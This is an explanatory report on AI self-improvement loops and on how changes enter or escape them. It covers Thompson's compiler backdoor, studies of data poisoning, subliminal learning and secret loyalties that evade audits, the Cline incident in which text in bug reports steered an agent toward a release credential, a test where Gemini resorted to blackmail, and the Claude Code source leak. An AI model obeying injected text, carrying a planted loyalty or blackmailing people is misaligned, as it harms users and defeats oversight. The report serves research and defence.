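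The agents had roughly ten times as many working hours as two people have in a week. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

Agents did much worse in an experiment from summer 2026 that Salvaggio describes. Its designers took research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. Without seeing the paper, the agents had to design a study to answer each question, carry it out and evaluate the results. The papers' authors then graded the work. The agents could handle the engineering, but they did not use feedback well, and they continued with approaches that had clearly failed instead of starting again.

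These results are compatible because the agents in Anthropic's safety project could check their score after every attempt and keep going until it rose, while agents in the conference experiment first had to decide what would count as an answer. Cunningham and colleagues found a similar split in developers' own tests, where models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem but often fail at complex debugging. They also cite Si and colleagues (2025), who found that people rated AI-generated research ideas highly, and Trehan and Chopra (2026), who found weaknesses in both the choice of ideas and their execution.

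### Salvaggio's objection

Salvaggio argues that the benchmarks behind METR's estimate mostly contain tasks that a program can grade automatically. Developers also train models on such tasks, rewarding whatever text leads to a correct answer, so rising scores aren't surprising. In Salvaggio's view, these gains are real, but they don't show that the models are improving at the other skills that self-improvement would require.

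The second part of the objection is that the agents in a group tend to have the same ideas, because they are usually copies of one model. Salvaggio compares a closed loop of such agents to a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker, where the sound loops until it breaks up into noise.

Anthropic responds to doubts about Claude's judgement by arguing that AI rarely advances through brilliant ideas. Those come years apart, and most of the work in between is scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Even if Claude never learns to choose good problems, each researcher can direct far more work than before. Anthropic also suspects that models will acquire research taste after lacking it for a while, as they did with the ability to explain jokes.

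Cunningham and colleagues weren't answering Salvaggio, but their model is a stronger reply to the point about grading. They separate the narrow ability to find better algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ability feeds back into the loop, and much of the work of finding better algorithms is easy to grade, since anyone can measure whether a program trains faster. A loop could therefore accelerate even if Salvaggio is right about the broad abilities and AI systems remain poor at most other jobs.

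That reply doesn't address variety or the conference experiment, where the task was choosing hypotheses, which is part of finding new algorithms and which no program can grade quickly. The Darwin Gödel Machine's results support Salvaggio on variety, since the system improved very little without its archive of different versions. They also show that a developer can build some variety into a loop, although every version in that archive used the same model to make its edits. It is still unclear whether different harnesses are enough or the models themselves have to differ.

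### Computing power as a limit

Even agents with plenty of ideas need chips to test them. How much this limits research depends on whether extra labour can make up for a lack of experiments, for instance by planning each one more carefully. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high when one input easily replaces the other. The table uses three illustrative elasticities to show how much faster research becomes when labour grows and computing stays fixed, assuming both start out equally important.

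| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard to replace experiments) | 1.8 times as fast | 2 times as fast |
| 1 (Cotra's assumption) | 3.2 times as fast | 32 times as fast |
| 2 (easy to replace experiments) | 4.3 times as fast | 266 times as fast |

The first row is Amdahl's law again, with half the work staying slow. In the third row, computing is hardly a limit at all.

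Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which row is closest to reality. They fitted two versions of the model to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and got conflicting results. The data also end before agents did much of the research, so even a clear answer might not hold now.

Most research computing goes to experiments rather than to training finished models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, and similar estimates for Chinese companies.

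If that balance is typical, a company may need far more chips to find a good training method than to use it. That would matter for control, because someone who obtained the method could skip most of the experiments.

The limit can also move, because more capable models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a further feedback loop. It is slower than the one through algorithms because someone has to build the chips and supply the electricity.

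### Proposals to slow the loop or ban it

On 12 September 2026, while METR was still working inside Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI developers to slow the improvement of their models so that safety measures could catch up. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic would slow down or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, since a company that stopped alone would only change who leads.

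The condition is reasonable up to a point, because a rival's self-improvement loop would keep running if one company paused. But every leading company could give the same reason for carrying on, and a slowdown would then need either a law or an agreement with inspections. Those inspections might be hard, since METR needed eleven weeks of access to one willing company to produce an estimate somewhere between 1.3 and 3.

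US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but Congress has not passed it.

The scope of a ban on recursive self-improvement would depend on how the law defined the term. Lorica, discussing the regulation of AI companies, also asks what counts as AI-driven self-improvement. Whitfill and Cunningham note that some people use the term for any feedback from a model's abilities to its own improvement. Such a broad definition could forbid a developer from using a coding agent to fix the agent's own timeout bug. Under Anthropic's definition, which requires full autonomy, the law would not have applied to any system the company had in mid-2026, including those already speeding up its research. Legislators could avoid the definition by limiting the pace of progress instead, but they would then need a measurement precise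 enough to distinguish, for example, 1.97 from a limit of 2.

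## How an outsider's change can enter the loop and survive into later versions

In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson described how a program that builds its own next version can carry a backdoor that nobody will find in its source code. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition its author chose. His example was a compiler, a program that translates readable source code into instructions a computer can run.

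### How Thompson hid a backdoor in a compiler

The compiler for the language C is written in C, so each version compiles the next. Thompson first gave a harmless example of information that survives only in the compiled program. Suppose the developers want `\v` to stand for a vertical tab, which is character number 11. The old compiler rejects `\v`, so they write 11 into the compiler's source and compile it. The new compiler accepts `\v`, so they can replace the 11 in the source with `\v`. The source now defines `\v` as `\v` and no longer contains the 11, but every later compiler still produces 11 because the one before it did.

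Thompson used the same trick for the backdoor:

1. Add a rule to the compiler's source: when compiling `login`, the program that checks passwords, insert code that also accepts a password Thompson knows.
2. Add another rule: when compiling the compiler itself, insert both rules.
3. Compile this source and install the result as the official compiler.
4. Delete both rules from the source.

Anyone who now reads the source of `login` or the compiler finds nothing wrong. If they recompile the compiler from its clean source, the installed compiler inserts both rules into the new copy.

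Thompson credited the idea to Paul Karger and Roger Schell's 1974 Air Force review of the security of Multics, an earlier operating system. He also tried it on another group at Bell Labs. Accounts differ on whether anyone noticed. Wheeler (2010) reports in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that nobody ever detected the backdoor. According to *Trusting Trust*, a set of online notes on the lecture, someone saw that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself, and accidentally removed the backdoor while fixing that growth.

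### Wheeler's check with a second compiler

David A. Wheeler's defence uses another compiler that is unlikely to contain the same backdoor. Henry Spencer posted the basic idea in 1998, and Wheeler developed it in his doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009).

Let *A* be the suspect compiler, *s* its published source code and *T* the second compiler. Write c(*s*, *T*) for the program that results when *T* compiles *s*. The check has two stages:

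*X* = c(*s*, *T*)

*Y* = c(*s*, *X*)

*X* will not match *A* byte for byte, because two compilers translate the same source into different instructions. But *X* and an untampered *A* should both behave exactly as *s* specifies, so they should produce identical files when they compile *s*. An untampered *A* that can reproduce itself from *s* is therefore identical to *Y*, the file *X* produces from *s*. If *A* contains Thompson's rules, *Y* lacks them, so *A* and *Y* differ.

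The second compiler has to be able to compile *s*, but it can be slow or even malicious, as long as it does nothing that affects this particular result. The compiler under test has to give the same output every time, since even a date stamped into the file can cause a false alarm. Someone also has to compare the files on a machine they trust.

Wheeler proved formally that, under these assumptions, a match means that the source code accurately describes the compiler. He also ran the check on four compilers, including GCC, which is large and widely used in industry, and a small compiler that had been deliberately corrupted. A match does not show that the source is harmless, but it means that people can again check the compiler by reading its source.

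### What carries over to AI

A line planted in a coding agent's harness would stay there until someone removed it, and no rule would be needed to reinsert it. A benchmark probably wouldn't reveal the line if none of the tasks triggered it. A reviewer could still find it by reading the code, though developers now leave much of that reading to other agents.

The weights are closer to Thompson's compiled program, because they can produce behaviour that no readable file describes. Models now write much of the code, and some of the data, used to train their successors. A model with a hidden behaviour could in principle pass it to its successor through the data it writes, even if the training code stayed clean.

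Wheeler's check cannot be applied exactly to model weights, because they have no source code that a person could read to learn what the model will do. The nearest equivalent is the training code together with the training data, which for a large model is far more text than anyone could read. Training is also not exactly repeatable. It usually starts from random numbers, and when many chips add up their results in a slightly different order, the rounding changes. Two runs on the same data would end with different weights even without tampering, so a mismatch would not be evidence of tampering. Developers can compare how two models behave, but this can miss a backdoor that has not been triggered.

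Ken Thompson could write a rule that made his compiler insert the same code every time. An attacker who relies on training has less control, because training passes behaviour on unreliably, and how unreliably has to be measured by experiment.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from data unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They filter out any reply that contains anything else, fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining numbers without the instruction, and ask it for its favourite animal. The student often picks cats.

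Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for some animals in a small open-weight model from the Qwen family. The teacher and student have to start from the same weights. This limits an outsider, but a developer who trains a new version on an older version's answers may well meet the requirement.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. Most experiments with open-weight models use LoRA, a method that saves computing by training a small add-on to the weights instead of changing all of them. The effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. With one size of add-on, a student model whose teacher favored wolves mentioned them in 50% of its answers with the same opening instructions as in training and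 13% with none, compared with 9% before training.

These results suggest that subliminal learning is a small risk when developers train all the weights of a new flagship model. They leave the risk for OpenAI's models uncertain, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

Evidence of inheritance also comes from a commercial model, Google's Gemini. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied what they call "hereditary traits" in Gemini, including confusion about the date and a tendency to resort to blackmail in a highly contrived test. By comparing Gemini's training with that of Olmo, an open model, they traced these two traits mainly to the teacher model that had written example answers for the training data. A third trait, negative emotion, depended less on the teacher.

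Deleting the examples that show the bad behaviour often worked poorly. For some small sets of prompts, dropping the prompts did not remove the date confusion and blackmail, but having a different teacher answer the same prompts did. Engels and Nanda of Google DeepMind don't know which examples carried the traits. Nobody had planted these traits, so the case shows accidental inheritance rather than an attack.

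Switching teachers resembles Wheeler's use of a second compiler, because both work only if the replacement doesn't share the original's fault. But a developer who switches teachers gets no exact match to confirm that the fault is gone, and the new teacher may have unwelcome traits of its own.

### How few documents it takes

An outsider can also plant behaviour by putting documents where a developer will collect them, such as public web pages. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the earlier assumption that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained a trigger phrase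 followed by gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the phrase and behave normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. It worked on the largest model even though the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text and the model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned finished models to obey harmful requests after a trigger, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data.

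Anthropic, which took part in the study, notes that the backdoors were simple and had low-stakes effects. Leading models also have far more than 13 billion weights, so applying the constant number to them is an extrapolation.

Souly and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor lasts. They taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. The weakening would help a developer who builds each version by training the last one further, but it would not much help one who starts afresh each time from the same web pages, since the poisoned documents would go in again.

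### When clean data makes the poison work

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A student model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. A student fine-tuned on the combined lists answered 72% of questions in German when they mentioned Michael, and none when they didn't.

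More training doesn't explain the change. When Clarke and colleagues trained the student on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps, it never answered in German. With 20 times as many poisoned lists, it did so at most 4% of the time.

Their explanation uses a simple model of what the student learns. In slightly simplified form, let *task* be 1 if the prompt asks for numbers and *name* be 1 if it mentions Michael, and otherwise 0. The student's tendency towards German is

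*a* × *task* + *b* × *name*

Every poisoned example has both the task and the name, so these examples establish only that *a* + *b* should be about 1. Training favours small weights, which in this model puts most of the effect on the task and keeps *b* small. A later question about the weather has *task* = 0, so the name alone has little effect. Adding clean examples pushes *a* towards 0, because they have the task without the name or any German influence. Then *b* has to be about 1, and the name triggers German in any conversation.

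Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in other settings:

| Poisoned examples | What the model learns to do on the trigger | Poison only | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a German-speaking teacher (Qwen3-8B) | Answer in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| The same (Gemma-3-4b) | Answer in German | 0% | 98.7% |
| Bird names no longer in use (Qwen3-8B) | Answer like a person from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
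| Cheating on graded tasks (Qwen3-8B) | Give misaligned answers, such as harmful advice | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Mislabelled pictures of digits (small image classifier) | Read other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The bird names came from a book, not a teacher model, so this effect doesn't require shared starting weights. It isn't limited to LoRA either, because the researchers trained all the weights in the image experiment. The increase in misaligned answers, which matters most for safety, was much smaller than the others. All the models were small, and Clarke and colleagues built the datasets themselves. The poisoned lists can work without clean ones. In one run with 100,000 poisoned lists alone, Gemma answered in German 74% of the time.

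The findings fit those of Souly and colleagues, whose poisoned documents were always mixed with far more clean text, so the contrast that the student needed may have been present from the start.

In a self-improvement loop, a developer can't clear a batch of data by training a test model on that batch alone, because the batch may have no effect in the test but create a backdoor when combined with the rest of the training data. Reading the data can also miss problems. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned.

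### The Cline incident

Outsiders have already used a weakness in an AI developer's automation to change what its users install. Cline is an open-source coding agent that people run from the command line or inside a code editor. On 21 December 2025, its developers set up Claude to sort bug reports on their public project page and let it run commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that anyone could file a report containing text that steered Claude into running commands of their choice. Claude couldn't change Cline's source code, but a flaw in the setup gave an attacker who steered it a way into the process that published new releases, which held the passwords for publishing them.

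A security researcher, Adnan Khan, reported this privately on 1 January 2026. Cline did not act until Khan made the problem public on 9 February. It then removed the bug-sorting agent within half an hour and began replacing the exposed credentials, but it deleted the wrong one and left a working one in place.

On 17 February, someone used that credential to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool. The main program was unchanged from the previous release, and the only addition was an instruction to install OpenClaw, a separate open-source AI agent, on the user's computer. About eight hours later, Cline published a clean version and cancelled the credential. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Microsoft's security team saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. Cline found no malicious code in the release and no theft of user data. The editor extensions,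 which it distributes separately, were unaffected.

The change existed only in the published package, so reading the source code would not have revealed it, as with Thompson's compiler. Cline checked its other releases from those two months by tracing them to recorded builds or comparing them with the source, and found no other unauthorised version. It now publishes each release with a signed record of the source and the build it came from.

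Unlike Thompson's backdoor, the change did not reproduce itself. The next release left it out, although OpenClaw stayed on affected computers until their owners removed it. Whoever published the package could have altered the coding agent instead. If any developers had then used that version to work on Cline, it might have added a change to Cline's source code. Nobody tried this, so the incident is evidence that an outsider can get a change into one release, but not that the change can survive into later ones.

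### Secret loyalties

An insider, such as an executive or an engineer with access to the training data, can introduce a change more easily than someone who has to rely on a bug report or a web page. In a 2025 report on how small groups could use AI to seize power, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned about secret loyalties, in which a model appears to work normally but covertly serves a particular person or group.

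If the model also helps to build its successor, the loyalty could outlast the insider's access. As with Thompson's compiler, the insider would need to succeed only once, because the model would write training data or code that gave the next version the same loyalty, and that version would do the same in turn.

Lamerton and Roger (2026) showed in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that a limited form of such a loyalty is possible. They fine-tuned three Qwen models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, to favour one politician. The models were meant to encourage users to act on extreme views when doing so would benefit the politician, and to behave normally otherwise. They showed the loyalty in about 70% of test conversations that met this condition, at most 2.5% of similar conversations that didn't, and at most 1% of those about a different politician.

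Lamerton and Roger then audited the models from outside, for example by questioning them or by writing the start of a revealing answer for them to complete. All five of their standard techniques failed to find the loyalty when the auditor didn't know which politician to ask about, even if the auditor knew what kind of conversation triggered it. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the best technique succeeded 17% of the time.

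Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations into ordinary ones and had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate 100 conversations for how worrying they were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When 3.125% was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was. These numbers are small, and the monitor gave its top rating to fewer than half of the poisoned conversations in the first sample, which would have contained about 12, but finding even one could be enough to start an investigation.

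The loyalty was also much harder to plant than a simple backdoor. In the same setup, a model learned to respond to a fixed phrase with a fixed sentence from fewer than 1,000 examples, while the loyalty took about 60,000 training conversations. An outsider who can slip in a few hundred documents probably can't create such a loyalty with Lamerton and Roger's methods, but an insider might be able to. Even after training on all 60,000 conversations, the behaviour was less dependable in the longer conversations of an automated audit. When the auditor knew both the politician and the condition, the behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of these conversations, and an untrained version of the smallest model gave answers that looked loyal even more often.

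The claim that a loyalty would pass from one version to the next has not been demonstrated. Lamerton and Roger did not have their loyal models train successors. The number lists and the Gemini study show that some traits do pass from teacher to student, but the traits in the first were simple preferences and those in the second were accidental. A loyalty would have to keep both its condition and its beneficiary through each round of training, and the model would have to pass it on without the insider's help. Later training might wear it away, as clean text weakened the backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted. But it might not, since Lamerton and Roger cite work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors persisted through safety training.

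Much would depend on who checks the data. Lamerton and Roger's monitor came from a different company than the models it protected. If a developer used a loyal model to screen the data for that model's successor, the screening would offer little protection. An insider with enough access to plant thousands of conversations might also be able to choose the monitor.

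## How leaked source code spreads beyond its owner's reach

A developer can also lose control of a coding agent's source code without any attack. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic published the source code of Claude Code by mistake. Within about a day, the code-sharing site GitHub had disabled thousands of repositories at Anthropic's request, and a programmer had rewritten the core of the program in another language.

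### A debugging file in a routine update

Anthropic distributes Claude Code through npm, a public registry for JavaScript software. Companies normally compress and scramble the source of a closed-source program before publishing it there, so that computers can run it but people can hardly read it. A source map is a file that links the scrambled program back to the original, which helps the company's programmers find bugs.

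Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code with its source map. The map pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage that held the full source code, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). *Inside Claude Code* puts the total at more than 512,000 lines in 1,900 files.

VentureBeat's *Claude Code's source code appears to have leaked* (2026) reports that a security researcher, Chaofan Shou, found the file and had posted a download link by 4:23 a.m. Eastern time. Developers copied the code to GitHub within hours. Anthropic removed the faulty version from npm, but that did not remove the copies.

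Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said the team had got one of the few manual steps in the release process wrong. It was the second such leak. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that an early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025. Few people copied it then; GitHub (2025) applied a notice from Anthropic that March to a network of just 15 repositories.

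### What a rival could do with it

The leaked files contained the harness, including the code that determines what information to send to the model and how to turn a request into a series of actions. They did not contain the weights of any Claude model, and Anthropic said they held no sensitive customer data or credentials.

They also contained dozens of features that Anthropic had apparently finished but not released. One keeps the agent working in the background while the user is idle. Another lets Claude review its latest session for possible improvements and carry what it learned into later conversations. If those lessons improve later work, this feature is a small self-improvement loop, and rivals could see how Anthropic was building it.

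A rival could study the harness and use the same methods in its own product. It could also connect the harness to a different model. The Darwin Gödel Machine's results showed that a good harness can help models it was not developed with, but Anthropic had built this one around Claude, so another model might need different instructions. To use Claude, the rival would still need an account, which Anthropic could close.

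Outside developers had already worked out parts of Claude Code from the scrambled version, and Axios considered the list of unreleased features the main new information. Roy Paz of the security company LayerX was more worried about attackers. He told Nolan that details of Anthropic's internal systems could help them get around its safeguards.

### From 8,100 repositories to 97

Anthropic filed a notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that shields a website from liability for files its users upload if it promptly removes those a copyright owner reports. No judge reviews the claim first. Anthropic listed one repository containing the leaked code, along with 96 forks (users' own copies of a repository).

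GitHub normally disables only the forks that a takedown notice identifies. If a network has more than 100 repositories, however, it can disable all of them when the copyright owner states that most of the forks infringe as much as the original repository. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that Anthropic had stated this, so GitHub disabled the whole network of about 8,100 repositories. Some reports mistakenly describe this as 8,100 separate notices.

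Many of the disabled repositories had nothing to do with the leak. GitHub also disabled forks of Anthropic's public Claude Code repository, which contains examples and documentation, probably because they belonged to the same network. One developer lost a fork that changed only a file of instructions for the agent.

Within hours, Anthropic asked GitHub to limit the removal to the 97 addresses in its notice, about 1% of what GitHub had disabled. Cherny said the wider removal was unintentional, and a colleague blamed "a communication mistake", according to Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*.

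*When Proprietary Code Escapes* (2026), a guide by the law firm Venable that uses this leak as its example, advises owners to list exact addresses and files. But people can make new forks while the lawyers are still compiling the list. A request to disable the whole network of forks avoids this problem but can also remove the work of people who copied nothing.

A more recent leak shows how quickly a network can grow. On 20 November 2026, someone published stolen files from the game Grand Theft Auto VI. The next day, a project to run them on PCs opened a repository. By 24 November, when GitHub posted a notice from the game's owner, Take-Two, the network had 3,007 repositories, according to The Raytrace's *Take-Two asks GitHub to remove Grand Theft Auto VI PC project* (2026).

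Copying is faster than any step of the legal process. Anyone can fork a public repository with one click or download it with one command. To remove a copy, the owner has to find it and write a notice, which GitHub then has to check. If only part of a repository infringes, GitHub may also give its user about one business day to make changes, under its *DMCA Takedown Policy*. GitHub acted within about a day in Anthropic's case, but a notice to GitHub does not delete copies on users' own computers.

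A takedown notice also has no effect on other hosts. Each needs its own notice, and a host outside the United States may ignore it. Some file-sharing networks have no operator who could receive one. *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It*, a developer's blog post on wshoffner.dev, says people had put the leaked code on such networks before Anthropic withdrew the package. The source is weak, but the claim is plausible because any of the thousands of people who had the files could have done it.

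### A rewrite before sunrise

Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer and heavy user of Claude Code, woke at four in the morning to messages about the leak and downloaded the code. Jin's girlfriend worried that having it could lead to legal trouble. In the project's description, *Rewriting Project Claw Code* (instructkr, 2026), Jin recalls rewriting the main features of the TypeScript original in Python, another programming language, and publishing the result before sunrise.

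Jin did this with OpenAI's Codex and a set of tools that ran several agents in parallel, had them review the code and kept them working until they finished. Jin acknowledged that the first version did less than the original. The project, Claw-Code, still gained 50,000 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) within two hours. Its developers later moved the main version to Rust, a faster language.

Claw-Code was meant to keep the leaked information available without risking a takedown, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedown Requests To Remove 8,000+ Copies of Claude Code* (2026). A month later, Jenkins found it still online, so the approach had worked up to then (*The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, 2026).

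### When a rewrite is still a copy

Copyright covers the way someone has written a program, not what the program does. Ball (2026), in *Anthropic Code Crisis Creates Copyright Contradiction*, explains that people may generally study someone else's code, work out how it functions and write something similar. To protect the function, the owner would need a patent, which takes much longer to get. Ball goes too far in adding that copyright stops applying once someone changes the order of operations. US law treats a translation as a derivative work, which needs the owner's permission, and courts compare the structure of two programs as well as their lines of code.

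The usual test for whether one program infringes the copyright in another comes from *Computer Associates v. Altai*, a 1992 appeals court decision. The court divides the original program into levels, from its overall purpose down to individual lines. At each level it sets aside general ideas, parts that are the only efficient way to do the job, parts that other software requires, and material that is already public. It then checks whether the second program copies what remains. Altai had sold a program that contained a competitor's code. When it found out, it assigned programmers who had not worked with that code to write a new version, and the court ruled that the new version did not infringe.

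Engineers call this a clean-room rewrite. The table shows how the main ways of reusing a leaked program compare.

| What someone does | Likely position under US copyright law |
|---|---|
| Posts the original files | Infringes, if the files have copyright |
| Translates them part by part, keeping the detailed structure | Probably creates a derivative work |
| Reads them, then writes new code for the same job | Depends on how much of the original's structure and wording ends up in the new code |
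| Gives a description of the functions to someone who has never seen the source and who writes new code from it | Usually creates an independent work |

Jin calls Claw-Code a clean-room rewrite, but it does not fit the last row. Jin describes studying the leaked code, and the same automated process read the original and produced the Python version. The project also included a command that compared the rewrite with a stored copy of the original. This does not prove infringement, because a clean room is only a way of showing that a program is independent. Without one, a court would have to compare the two programs in detail.

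Jenkins thinks Claw-Code is probably a derivative work and doubts that the main exceptions to copyright would apply. US courts have allowed companies to copy code while studying a product to make something compatible with it, and in *Google v. Oracle* the Supreme Court allowed Google to reuse the commands programmers used to call on Java. No court has ruled on Claw-Code, which may go further than these uses because it could replace Claude Code for some paying customers.

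A developer could get closer to a real clean room by having one agent describe what the program does and another, without access to the source, write new code from the description. One person could do this in perhaps a night, whereas a company once needed two teams of engineers. It is unclear whether courts would accept two sessions of the same model as separate. The claim that the new code was written independently would be weaker if the model had trained on the leaked code, because the second agent might reproduce parts of it from memory.

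### Copyright in code that an AI wrote

Anthropic may not have an enforceable copyright in Claude Code, because US law protects only human authorship and Claude reportedly writes about 90% of the code.

The US Copyright Office said in a January 2025 report that copyright "does not extend to purely AI-generated material" (quoted in NYSBA's *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works*). People can still have copyright in what they write themselves and in how they select, arrange or modify an AI's output. The Office maintained this view in a January 2026 court filing, arguing that an image made by the AI image generator Midjourney was not copyrightable, even as part of a picture that a person had edited (U.S. Copyright Office, 2026).

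The courts have ruled only on the extreme case, in which an AI system is named as the author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture this way, and the US Copyright Office refused. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, four weeks before the leak. The appeals ruling stands, but the Supreme Court could still take up the question in another case, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026). Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had directed the system, but he raised this too late for the courts to decide it.

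That second argument is the one that matters for a coding agent, because Anthropic's engineers tell Claude what to build. It is at issue in *Allen v. Perlmutter*, where Jason Allen wants to register the picture in the Copyright Office's filing. Allen used more than 600 prompts to make the original image, and the Office decided that they did not make him its author. The court had not ruled by 7 July 2026, when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) reviewed the case. If hundreds of prompts do not make someone an author, a short bug report to an agent is unlikely to.

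Venable states without qualification that copyright does not protect code that is largely AI-written. The courts have not gone that far, and Anthropic would have good counterarguments. Its engineers decide which features to build, reject some of Claude's work and rewrite other parts. They could claim copyright in the lines they wrote and in their arrangement of the code as a whole, even if the lines Claude wrote were not protected.

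A claim based on arrangement would work best against someone who posted all 1,900 files unchanged, and would be much weaker against a rewrite that organised the program differently. Anthropic would also have to show which parts people had written or arranged, because the Copyright Office requires applicants to limit their claims to their own contributions. US owners normally have to register a work before they can sue over it, so Anthropic could not avoid the question in court.

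Whether the copyright is valid rarely comes up in a takedown, because the owner only has to state in good faith that the material infringes. A user can dispute the notice, and the host may then restore the files unless the owner sues. A doubtful copyright is therefore useful for removing copies from GitHub but risky to rely on in a lawsuit. Ball suspects that Anthropic may prefer not to pursue such cases aggressively.

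Anthropic also argued for a narrower view of copyright when authors sued it for downloading pirated books. Its lawyers said the source of the books should not matter if Anthropic put them to a transformative use. The judge rejected this as a general rule, and Anthropic settled for about $1.5 billion. A rival that had trained a model on the leaked code could make the same argument against Anthropic, but it would have to overcome the judge's reasoning.

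### Trade secrets and contracts

Trade-secret law does not require a human author, so it suits AI-written code better than copyright law does. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must be valuable because others do not generally know it. A court can award damages and order people to stop using a secret. In extraordinary cases, it can have copies seized without warning the person who holds them.

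The leak weakened Anthropic's position on both conditions. A rival could cite the similar leak a year earlier and question whether a release process with an unchecked manual step was a reasonable measure. Venable also warns that wide disclosure can end the protection entirely, and thousands of people had the code within hours. The Act covers someone who knows they received a secret by mistake, so an early downloader who recognised the error might still be liable. That provision would not help much against a company that learned the same methods months later from public articles.

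Contracts do not depend on secrecy or authorship. Anthropic can enforce its terms of use against customers who accepted them, and confidentiality agreements against its own staff and contractors. Take-Two likewise claimed in its notice that the repository broke the game's terms of service. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and someone who downloads the code from a stranger's repository may never have done so.

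The code had also been unusually exposed from the start, because Anthropic sends a scrambled version of it to every user. heise online's *Claude Code Leak* concludes that companies can probably no longer protect their intellectual property merely by keeping source code secret. This may well be true of software that runs on customers' computers. But Anthropic keeps Claude's weights on computers it controls, so a similar packaging mistake in Claude Code would not release them.

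## How a model is copied through its answers or by theft of its weights

An outsider who can't reach a model's weights can still copy much of what it does by training another model on its answers. The copy is imperfect, and the weights would be worth more to a thief, but anyone who can open an account can collect answers. In 2026, US companies and government agencies accused several Chinese AI developers of copying models this way on a huge scale.

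### How distillation works

Developers call this kind of training distillation. The model that gives the answers is the teacher, and the model in training is the student. Suppose a company wants its own model to become better at fixing bugs:

1. The company writes 100,000 bug reports, or has a model write them, and attaches the faulty code to each.
2. It sends each report to the teacher and saves the answer, with any reasoning the teacher writes out.
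3. It tests each fix and throws away the ones that fail.
4. It fine-tunes its own model on the rest.

In the last step, the student works through each saved answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and training raises the probability it gives to the token the teacher chose. For a prompt *x* and an answer made of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂, …, *y*ₙ, training lowers the total

−[log *q*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *q*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log *q*(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)]

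where *q* is the student's probability for a token, given everything before it. A token to which the student gave a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the total. Once training has raised that probability to 0.8, the token adds only 0.2.

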